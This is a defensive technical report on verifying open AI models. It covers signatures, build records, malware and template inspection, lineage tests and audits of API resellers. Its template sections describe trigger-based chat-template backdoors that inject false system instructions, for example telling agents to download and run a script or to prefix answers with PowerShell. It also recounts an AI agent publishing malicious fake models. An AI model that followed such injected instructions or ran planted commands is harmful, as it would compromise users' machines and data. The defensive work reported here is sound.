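Suppose a model has seven files: four shards, each containing part of the weights, plus a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. The template is a short text file that arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the form the model expects. An attacker who controls the repository replaces the second shard and edits the template without changing either file's size. The attacker doesn't have the maker's signing key or access to the maker's website.

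| Check | Changed shard | Changed template |
|---|---|---|
| File names and sizes | Missed | Missed |
| Hashes posted in the same repository | Missed, because the attacker updates them | Missed, for the same reason |
| Hashes of all files from the maker's website | Caught | Caught |
| Maker's signature over the weights only | Caught | Missed |
| Maker's signature over all files | Caught | Caught |

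A signature on the weights alone doesn't cover the smaller files released with them, such as the chat template. The template affects what the model reads in every conversation, so changing it can change the model's answers without touching the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that people often edit or add templates after signing, and that open hubs rarely sign the complete bundle.

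By default, OMS signs the template along with every other file except those associated with git, according to its Sigstore documentation. Users can tell it to ignore other files, so a deployer should check that the signed list includes every file its software will load. A GGUF model usually stores the template in the same file as the weights, so a hash of the whole file covers both.

### Build records and bills of materials

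A signed list of hashes identifies the files but doesn't show how the maker produced them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording this. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record contains who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the inputs. For a model, the build is the training run, and the inputs include the datasets and any base model.

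Training is harder to record than an ordinary software build. According to *Same same but also different*, Google's guidance on the subject (Chuvakin, 2025), training often involves improvised steps that no central configuration records. Developers also have to decide how much detail to record about the data, from just a dataset's name to the identity of every example in it. Even a complete SLSA record ends with the build, so it doesn't cover how the model reached the deployer.

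A bill of materials lists what went into a product. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for software, and both now have versions for AI that can list datasets, base models and software dependencies. If someone discovers a problem in a dataset or base model, an organisation can search its bills of materials for everything that used it. Like SLSA, they don't show which hub supplied the file.

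Most uploaders don't provide the information a useful bill of materials needs. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.92 million Hugging Face models and found that only 29.6 percent named a base model and 7.1 percent named a training dataset.

Signing a build record or bill of materials shows who made its claims and prevents other people from changing them undetected, but the claims can still be false. CoSAI's approach relies on deployers to decide whose claims to believe and to stop trusting anyone whose claims turn out to be false.

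### Certificates and marks on electronic parts

Electronics buyers also use documents and physical marks to check that parts are the ones the maker released. A certificate of conformance is a supplier's statement that a shipment meets the order's specification. It usually identifies the parts by part number, date code and lot code. These codes are the only link between the paper and the chips, and anyone can print them. A counterfeiter can copy one genuine certificate and use it for thousands of fakes marked with the same codes.

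Some suppliers mark chips with ink that contains a chosen sequence of plant DNA, which a laboratory can sample and compare with its records. The US Defense Logistics Agency began requiring such marks on some microcircuits in 2012. Counterfeiters can't easily reproduce the ink, but the mark is only on the package. A chip pulled from scrapped equipment may still have its genuine mark, and if a distributor applied the ink, the mark shows only that the part passed through that distributor.

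A signed list of hashes is stronger here than a paper certificate of conformance, because nobody can transfer it to a different model, whose files would not match the hashes. Paper's one advantage is that a supplier that issues a false certificate may have broken a contract, while the maker of a free model has usually promised nothing.

### What happens when someone converts the model

Quantizing a model, fine-tuning it or merging it with another produces a new file with a different hash, so the maker's signature on the original doesn't cover it. Many people run quantized models and may never use the files the maker signed.

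Someone who quantizes a signed model can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this signature shows only who published it. A dishonest converter can also sign a backdoored file. To confirm that a quantized file came from the signed original, someone has to repeat the conversion and check that the result is identical.

Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, two of which contained no model file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available, and only the record of the software and machine was missing.

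This record matters because two honest conversions of the same model can differ. Some processors round intermediate results differently, which can change the numbers the converter stores. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than usual. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. When they also used the list of parts the publisher had stored at higher precision and a compiler setting that controls rounding, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor.

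Some conversions also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics gathered by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, and none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. Using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. The publisher therefore has to supply the original matrix and include its hash in the signed record.

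If exact reproduction isn't possible, the verifier has to allow for small differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. In a model with 1.1 billion weights in the affected format, Liu and Tsai found that almost two million small, randomly placed edits could pass as normal variation. With carefully chosen edits, they also made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

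Checking only a sample of the file doesn't help much. If an attacker has changed one block out of *N*, repeating the conversion for *k* randomly chosen blocks finds the change with probability *k*/*N*, so checking 1 percent of the file would miss it 99 times out of 100.

Each conversion needs its own signed record. Liu and Tsai recommend that it include the original's hash, the conversion settings, the importance matrix, the software environment and the other components, such as the template. None of the signing or attestation standards they examined requires all of this.

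For new conversions, turning off one compiler optimisation is a simple fix for part of the problem. In the main test, it made the two types of processor produce matching results in all four quantization formats, with almost no loss of quality. As of September 2026, the optimisation was not off by default in llama.cpp, the program that Liu and Tsai studied. Even an exact match can't reveal a model whose maker designed it to misbehave only after quantization, because a conversion without tampering reproduces the attack.

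Repeating a fine-tune takes much more compute than repeating a quantization and may not produce identical weights, so the deployer usually has to rely on a signed statement from the fine-tuner that gives the base model's hash. For a merge, the statement should give the hash of every source model. CoSAI recommends a new signature after each change, so that a deployer can follow the signatures back to the original. If one step is unsigned, the deployer has to look in the model's weights or behaviour for evidence of its origin.

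## Inspecting the files for malware and hidden instructions

After verifying where the files came from, the deployer looks inside the package for code and hidden instructions, mostly without running anything.

### What a model package contains

The weights take up nearly all the space in a model package, which also has a configuration file that describes the model's architecture, a tokenizer, usually a chat template, and sometimes Python scripts. How much harm the weights file can do depends on its format.

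A pickle file, Python's general format for saving objects, holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them as it opens the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the risky instructions into those that import a function, those that call it and those that alter an existing object. Legitimate files use these instructions to rebuild the layers of a network, but an attacker can use them to run commands on the computer.

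Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3 percent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Adapters can also use pickle. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes files labelled as LoRA weights that ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers when a program loaded them. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

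Scripts can do the same damage whatever format the weights are in. A configuration file can tell the loading library to build the model using Python files from the repository. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run such files only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. Some repositories include a script and rely on people to run it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and showed over 200,000 downloads. Its malware came from a file called `loader.py`, so inspecting only the weights would have missed it.

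Safetensors is a much simpler format. The file starts with a header that lists each tensor, or block of weights, with its type, shape and position. The weights follow, and the file contains no instructions to execute. According to the loader's source code on docs.rs, the tensors must follow one another without gaps, and the last must end exactly where the file ends. The documentation there says the ban on gaps prevents anyone from making a file that is valid in two formats at once.

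GGUF puts everything needed to run a model into one file. The format's specification, in the copy distributed by Debian, sets out four parts:

- a header, which gives the format version and the number of entries to expect
- metadata, such as the model's name, its architecture and usually its chat template
- a tensor table, which gives the name, shape, type and position of each tensor
- the weights themselves

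A program that loads a GGUF file reads the parts listed in the table and ignores anything after them.

| Format | Can opening it run code? | Can it carry data after the weights? | Where is the chat template? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes | Yes | In a separate file |
| Safetensors | No | No, the loader rejects the file | In a separate file |
| GGUF | Not by design | Yes, and loaders ignore it | Usually inside the file |

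Safetensors is the safest of the three formats, but it restricts only the weights file, so a repository can contain a valid safetensors file and a malicious script.

### What a chat template can do

The chat template is a small program, written in Jinja2, that arranges each conversation into the form the model expects. The software that runs the model applies it before every reply. Templates need conditions and loops to handle features such as tool use. An attacker can also use a condition to add an instruction only when the user's message contains a particular phrase, which creates a backdoor without changing the weights.

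*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested such templates on 18 models from seven families. It compared the original and altered templates, with and without the trigger, using 500 factual questions in each case. The models answered about 90 percent correctly with their original templates, and almost as many with the altered template when the trigger was absent. With the altered template and the trigger, accuracy fell to 15 percent. The wrong answers were still fluent and plausible. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

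In another test, the altered template told models to include an attacker's web address in their answers. When the trigger was present and the address was in plain view, they did so about 90 percent of the time. They never did so without the trigger. The attacks worked about equally well in all four programs that Fogel and colleagues used to run the models.

Malicious templates can also take over agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents' security, the attack succeeded in 61 percent of cases with one model, 69 percent with another and 19 percent with a third. Without the trigger, the success rate never exceeded 0.8 percent. When the attack failed on the third model, it was usually because the model kept to the user's task or reached its reasoning limit, not because it recognised the attack.

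Defences that filter user messages or retrieved documents helped little, because the template's text reaches the model as a system instruction, which models normally treat as coming from the operator. On a different test, one defence cut the attack's success rate from 83 to 36 percent for one model, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. Finding the instruction before deployment is much easier, since the template is plain text that anyone can read.

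### The inspection in order

1. **List every file in the pinned version.** Weights, configuration, tokenizer, template and documentation are normal. Scripts, executables and archives need an explanation, and a "model" with no weights should fail immediately.
2. **Refuse formats that execute code.** This costs less than it might seem to, since over 90 percent of the popular repositories in Qin and colleagues' sample had no pickle files. If a model exists only as a pickle, the deployer can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine.
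3. **Scan statically.** A static scanner examines files without running them.
4. **Read the template and configuration.** The configuration shouldn't name any Python file that the inspector hasn't read.
5. **Check where each weights file ends.** It should end where its own header or tensor table indicates.
6. **Load the model in isolation.** Only this last step requires running anything from the package.

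Datasets need a similar inspection because they can also carry code. In the July breach of Hugging Face, intruders used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Hugging Face said it found no evidence that the intruders had altered any public model or dataset.

### How often scanners are wrong

Qin and colleagues tested four pickle scanners on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. One of the four, DITTO, is their own.

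| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files passed | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 s |

The two error columns count only files that the scanner could read, so PickleScan's zero excludes seven malicious files that none of the three older scanners could process. If a scan doesn't finish, the deployer should treat the file as having failed the scan.

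The older scanners judge a file mainly by which functions it imports, which causes false alarms because harmless and malicious files can import the same function. DITTO instead works through the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, records how the file would use each function, and gives the relevant part of the record to a language model to judge. The result depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, but with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. Its creators also assembled the test set, so DITTO may do worse against attacks they haven't seen.

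A Hugging Face repository without a malware warning isn't necessarily clean. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, Hugging Face scans every file each time a repository changes, but a missing result can mean the scan hasn't finished or has failed. Cornelißen reports that the malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, which would exclude many of the largest weights files.

The scanners also have to support the file's format. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that Hugging Face's scanner flagged only 5,137 of 13,466 files in formats that can run code, mainly because it looked only for pickle. Hugging Face later added more scanners, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two malicious test files that it labelled "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format. A deployer should check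 that the scanner read the file before relying on its result.

Attackers have repeatedly got malicious files past scanners, and scanners also flag harmless files. Hugging Face had marked 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample as unsafe, and all 21 were harmless. False alarms like these make large totals hard to interpret. For example, The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

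### Reading the template

In the attacks that Fogel and colleagues tested, the malicious part took up fewer than ten lines of a template that could run to hundreds, so an inspector reading from top to bottom could easily miss it. The researchers recommend comparing the template line by line with the maker's original, which leaves only the differences to read.

Some of those differences will be legitimate, since converters and companies often customise templates. Fogel and colleagues consider the comparison impractical on a large scale for this reason, but a deployer checking one model may have only a few lines to judge. In April 2026, the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so an organisation that has approved a template can also recognise it by its hash in other repositories.

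The inspector should check the template for any condition that depends on particular words in the user's message, and for instructions to the model. Web addresses and commands are also suspicious. If a modified model has no official template, the base model's template is a good substitute for comparison.

Teams can also load a template they have reviewed themselves instead of the one in the GGUF file, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) advises. This protects them even if someone later changes the template in the repository.

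An attacker can also use a template to compromise the computer directly if the software that processes the template has a flaw. In 2024, researchers found that one popular program for running GGUF models let templates execute code. Its developers fixed this by restricting what templates could do, but such restrictions can't stop a template from adding text, which is its normal function.

### Checking where the file ends

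An inspector can use the tensor table to calculate how long a GGUF file should be. The weights start at the first multiple of 32 bytes after the table, unless the metadata sets a different alignment. The inspector then finds the tensor that ends farthest into the file.

Suppose the tensor table ends at byte 7,340,050:

- The next multiple of 32 is 7,340,064, so the weights start there.
- The farthest tensor starts 5,000,000,000 bytes later.
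- It contains 4,096 × 4,096 weights at 2 bytes each, or 33,554,432 bytes.
- The file should therefore end at 7,340,064 + 5,000,000,000 + 33,554,432 = 5,040,894,496 bytes.

If the file is actually 5,052,364,496 bytes long, it has 11,470,000 bytes that the table doesn't account for. That is only 0.23 percent of the file, too little to notice from the size on a download page. Up to 31 zero bytes of padding at the end would be normal. Anything more needs an explanation, as does any gap between tensors larger than the required padding.

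The length check is quick because it needs only the beginning of the file and its total length. Unlike an antivirus program, which has to identify a malicious program, it only has to show that the file contains data the model doesn't use.

The safetensors loader automatically checks that a file's length matches its header. The file starts with 8 bytes that give the length of the header. An example on docs.rs has a 60-byte header and a single tensor of four 4-byte numbers, so the file must be exactly 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes long, and the loader would reject it if it had one more byte.

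### The scan of 26 November 2026

Real attackers have used both templates and the space after the weights. The five malicious repositories mentioned earlier were found in a scan of Hugging Face that Düzgün ran on 26 November for Malspark, a security project. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), the scan covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files and read 572,184 chat templates without running them. About one in 45,000 of these repositories was malicious.

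Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Each had an 11.47 MB Windows program after its last tensor, the same size as the extra data in the example above. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and let someone control the computer remotely. The template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and launched it. Loading the model didn't launch the program.

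The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted agents. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands might have done so without the user seeing anything. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the timdedid files because these tools detect malicious programs, and the files contained only text.

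The Mir2k account uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with ordinary templates, and replaced the templates on the 26th. An inspector who read only the templates on the 25th would have passed both models. The length check would have caught them from the start, because the hidden programs were already in the files. An organisation that had pinned the earlier version would still have had a hidden program on its disks, but wouldn't have received the template meant to get users to run it.

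A passing inspection result is no longer valid once the repository changes, even by one line of a template. To save time, the deployer can compare file hashes and repeat the full inspection only for the files that changed.

### Loading the model

The last step is to load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does. The JFrog case of 24 November, in which an AI agent published fake models, is a good guide to what this machine should and shouldn't have.

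The first of those models, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, was built to run malicious code in several ways. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, it included two malicious pickle files, and its template was written to break out of the template software. According to ThreatRoundup, the default settings of PyTorch 2.6 and later would have blocked the pickle files, and Hugging Face's transformers library would have blocked the template. Neither protection would have helped a user who had turned on `trust_remote_code`. The second model had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face, but listing its files would have shown that it wasn't a model.

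The code saved the passwords and keys it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would have let the stolen data out. The first victim was the attacking agent, which tested the model 14 seconds after uploading it and so published its own OpenAI key and database password.

The test machine should therefore contain no credentials or private data, and ideally have no network connection. The deployer can download the files on another machine and copy them across. If the test machine needs to reach Hugging Face, it should be able to download but not upload. Any attempt by the package to make a connection or start another program is a reason to reject it.

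A test that finds nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than one that does, because a malicious file may stay inactive during the test. The Mir2k program, for example, checks for signs of analysis before it continues, and a template with a trigger does nothing harmful until the trigger appears.

Isolation also protects against flaws in the loading software. In 2026, the security company Zafran found several in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a malicious repository could run code even if the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so it could load code that it hadn't checked. One of the flaws affected models already downloaded.

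On 1 May, Hugging Face fixed the flaws Zafran had found. The fix, in version 0.38.0, moves the check to the point where the code loads. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers and said Hugging Face had acknowledged it. Users should update, but refusing packages with unexplained Python files would have protected them before anyone knew about the flaws.

PyTorch's safer setting, like other loaders that allow only approved functions, can also reject harmless models. PickleBall, another such loader, failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. When this happens, converting the model to safetensors on the isolated machine is better than turning the protection off.

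### Compared with visual and X-ray inspection

Inspecting a model's files is much like examining a chip before testing it electrically. A chip inspector looks for scratches and false markings, and uses X-rays to check whether the parts inside the package are where they should be. A model inspector does much the same by listing the files and checking the tensor table. Both inspectors look for anything physically or structurally wrong, without needing to know when or how an attack would take effect.

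These checks are easier to do well on files than on chips. A chip inspector often has to judge by eye whether a surface has been sanded, and X-ray imaging missed most of the fakes that GAO bought. Comparing a file's length with its table requires no such judgment and catches all data added after the weights, however harmless it looks. The check also takes almost no computation, so a deployer can run it on every file instead of a sample.

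Neither inspection shows what the part will do in use. Someone who trains a backdoor into a model can save it as a valid safetensors file of the right length, with the maker's original template and no scripts. The file would pass all six steps because only its weight values would be wrong.

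## Checking that a model is the one it is said to be

A well-formed file can still contain the wrong model. A matching hash rules this out for an exact copy of the maker's release, but not for a fine-tune, merge or quantized version made by somebody else. Hashes also don't help with a model behind a paid API, because the deployer receives its answers but not the file.

### Comparing a download with its claimed parent

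False claims about a model's origin have often come to light only because volunteers checked. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) gives two examples from 2024. The Llama3-V project turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Reflection-70B was promoted as a breakthrough fine-tune until people compared its weights with other models' and found the claims did not hold up.

The quickest check is to compare the configuration and tokenizer with those of the claimed base model. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of layers or the shapes of the weight matrices, so a difference in either contradicts the label unless the uploader mentions adding or removing layers. A match proves little, since anyone can train a new model to a published design. OpenLLaMA has the same shapes as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently.

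The weights are much better evidence. Cosine similarity is a simple way to compare them: it is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, and quantization adds only rounding errors. Bin Adil and Aamir found a similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B and the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. They needed only 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file because their tool samples the same positions in every model.

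The tool, modelDNA, combines this measure with three others, including how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, and converts the result into a probability. It names a parent only if the probability is at least 0.90. In a test on 13 real models with well-documented origins, it picked the right parent every time, and none of 107 wrong pairings scored above 0.66. With samples this small, the true false positive rate could still be almost 3 percent, and the true miss rate about 20 percent.

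A similarity score means little unless it is compared with scores for unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on one of these measures. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's.

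### Testing whether two models started independently

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with an exact false alarm rate. The test relies on the fact that the order of the thousands of hidden units in each layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Training starts from random weights, so unit 17 in one model has no relationship to unit 17 in another model trained separately. In a fine-tuned model, however, each unit keeps the position it had in the parent.

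The test works like this:

1. In each layer, measure the cosine similarity between every unit's weights in the first model and every unit's weights in the second.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity.
3. Calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation, *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*h*(*h*² − 1)). Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between a unit and its partner.
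4. Convert each layer's result into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were independent, and combine the layers.

If every unit pairs with its counterpart, all the differences are zero and *r* is 1. For independent models, *r* should be close to 0.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama design, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, generally with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Four models unrelated to Llama 2 had p-values between 0.16 and 0.60 when compared with it. The user sets the false alarm rate by choosing a p-value threshold, so a threshold of 1 percent would wrongly link about one unrelated pair in 100. The test still worked on Llemma, which started as a Llama 2 model and was trained on 750 billion more tokens (the units of text that models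 process).

Anyone can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Each unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights, which have to be shuffled together, so a more robust version matches units between the two models once by each set and checks whether the matches agree. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but they behaved as valid p-values should on 141 pairs of unrelated models. The test also located the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had kept when it pruned the model to make Llama 3.2 3B.

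| Change to the model | modelDNA | Independence tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Right parent for all 13 models | Detected, even after very long training |
| Merging | Recovers the proportions if the user lists the possible parents | Detects layers copied from another model |
| Pruning | Fails if the number of layers changes | Robust version detects it |
| Shuffling hidden units | Defeats three of the four measures | Defeats the basic version only |
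| Distillation (training on another model's answers) | Not detected | Not detected |

Another method, *SELF* (2025), compares the singular values and eigenvalues of weight matrices, which summarise a matrix and don't change when its units are reordered. It recognised pruned and merged models, as well as six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, some of which simpler weight comparisons missed.

Most merging methods take roughly a weighted average of the parent models, so a regression on the sampled weights can estimate each parent's proportion. For Monarch-7B, whose author published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The estimates can be misleading if the list of possible parents is incomplete.

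A positive result shows that two models are related, but not that the fine-tune is the one it is claimed to be. Zhu and colleagues' tests can't distinguish a parent from a child, or either from a sibling. A backdoored fine-tune also passes, since it descends from the base model.

A model's weights are stronger evidence of which model it was derived from than its outputs are. By one measure of next-word predictions, Code Llama, which was derived from Llama 2, differs more from Llama 2 than Amber does, even though Amber was trained independently.

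A maker can make a model easier to identify from its outputs by planting a fingerprint. In one method that Zhu and colleagues describe, the maker fine-tunes the model on a secret random string. Anyone who knows the string can later enter the start of it and see whether the model completes it. This mainly helps makers find copies of their own models. A deployer can use it only if the maker planted a fingerprint and shares the secret. A fingerprint is also easier to imitate or remove when many people know the secret.

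### Testing a model through its answers

Many organisations pay to use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. Some buy access from a reseller, or relay, which forwards their requests to a model of its choice and can save money by choosing a cheaper one.

Asking a model what it is doesn't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually named their family and developer but gave correct details of their size or precision less than 5 percent of the time. A hidden instruction could also make them claim to be a different model. Benchmarks are poor at detecting quantization because it affects performance so little. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent at full precision and 77.8 percent when quantized.

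A two-sample test compares the full range of answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a version that compares answers token by token. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, then calculates:

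difference = average agreement within the reference + average agreement within the service − 2 × average agreement between them

Suppose two answers from the reference agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service agree at 14, and one from each agree at 11. The difference is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both used the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to 0. To decide whether 4 is too large, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the answers into two random groups and recalculate the difference. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, the service fails if its result is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones.

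### How much a failed test means

Gao and colleagues compared models using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 answers from each model. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it detected a typical quantized or watermarked model about three times in four.

Suppose a buyer tests 100 services, of which ten secretly use a quantized model. At the median power, the test should catch 7.7 of the ten and wrongly flag 4.5 of the 90 honest ones, so about 63 percent of the flagged services would actually be using a quantized model. If the buyer retests the flagged services on new answers and rejects only those that fail again, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.2 and the buyer still catches about six of the ten, assuming that errors in the two rounds are unrelated.

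The power may be much lower in practice. Cai and colleagues tried the same kind of test on 8-bit models, with similar prompts and answers of the same length. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to 5 percent, no better than chance. For larger models, it fell to about 5 percent when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version. It's unclear why the two papers' results differ so much. A deployer with the original weights can measure the test's power for its own case by quantizing the model and checking how often the test detects the change.

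Someone who can run the original model can also use a more sensitive test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, request one answer per prompt from the service and generate many with the original. They score how unlikely the original model would be to produce each answer, then find where the service's answer ranks among the original's. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. This test detected quantization better than Gao and colleagues' method with the same number of requests. It also uses ordinary prompts, which a dishonest service can't easily recognise as a test.

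### Closed models

For a closed model, whose weights are not public, the official API can serve as the reference. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompt models to make simple choices, such as picking a number or colour at random. Models pick some answers more often than others, and these answers differ from model to model.

Suppose a prompt asks for heads or tails. The official model answers heads in 600 of 1,000 tries, but the relay answers heads in only 20 of 50. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.005, so a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 200 audits. Miao and colleagues use five prompts and combine the p-values, giving the smallest ones the most weight. If the other four prompts each gave a p-value of 0.5, the combined value would be about 0.025, and the relay would still fail at the 5 percent level.

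An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time collection of 5,000 official answers. Miao and colleagues tested substitutions among 16 models. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the audit was correct in more than 99.5 percent of decisions on average, counting both honest and substituted services. In simulations, the method could also identify the substitute from a list of candidates and estimate how often the relay used it. These results cover only complete changes of model, not quantized copies of the same one.

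### What audits of resellers found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as genuine. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Some unofficial resellers of closed models appear to serve a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such resellers that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which matches a model's answers to a database of known models. Two offerings of GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B.

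Zhang and colleagues also tried the fingerprint test on six set-ups where they knew the true model. It wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. With a 3 percent false-alarm rate, 24 honest offerings would produce less than one false alarm on average, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain eleven failures. Gao and colleagues' test missed 19 percent of substitutions in the same trial.

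A model can pass a fingerprint test and still be less accurate than the official version. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent, compared with 84 percent for the official API. The resellers may have changed the model's settings or instructions, but Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, a more recent audit, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They used factual questions that the real model answers correctly but cheaper models tend to get wrong. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. Low prices look like a warning sign, but the difference between the groups could be due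 to chance (p = 0.07).

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven results changed from pass to fail or the reverse. A single pass is therefore weak evidence about what a relay will serve a month later. Their audit also found problems that a model test would miss. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API, and at least one charged for the extra tokens.

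### Honest services that fail

Two honest services can give different answers from the same weights because they round numbers differently. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and compared several services with their own copies of two models, and the outputs never matched exactly over 100 prompts. A test that requires identical answers would therefore reject honest services.

Changes in settings cause larger differences. When Miao and colleagues added a short neutral instruction or slightly changed the sampling settings without changing the model, some models often failed the audit. DeepSeek's model failed almost every audit when told to answer directly, use lowercase or follow a set format. A relay that adds its own instructions may be breaking its promise to the customer, but it isn't necessarily substituting the model. Before accusing a relay of substitution, a buyer should ask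 about its settings and repeat the test with matching ones.

Testers can also include normal variation in the reference. *DiFR* (2025) pools answers from honest set-ups that use different processors and software, and checks a service's tokens against what the model should have produced. It still reliably detected 4-bit quantization, but sometimes missed very small changes to the sampling settings. The method works best when the tester's equipment closely matches the provider's.

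A dishonest relay can try to recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model, though this is harder when the prompts look ordinary. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the strongest protection, because it can prove to the customer which model is running. In their trial, the hardware reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3 percent under heavy use, but the provider has to agree to install it.

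### The known-good part

Chip laboratories similarly compare a suspect part with a known-good one from the manufacturer. The comparison can reveal differences that aren't on the data sheet. Its main weakness is that authentic samples of old chips can be as hard to find as the parts the buyer wanted.

The method transfers very well to open models because anyone can download the reference for free, and it doesn't vary between batches. The deployer should still verify the reference's hash or signature, because a fake model would pass the check if it matched a fake reference.

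For closed models, the reference is the official service, which the maker can change at any time, so Wu and colleagues collected new official answers for each round of tests. Many customers of unofficial resellers use them because the official API is unavailable where they are. They would have to rely on official answers that somebody else collected, which may be out of date.

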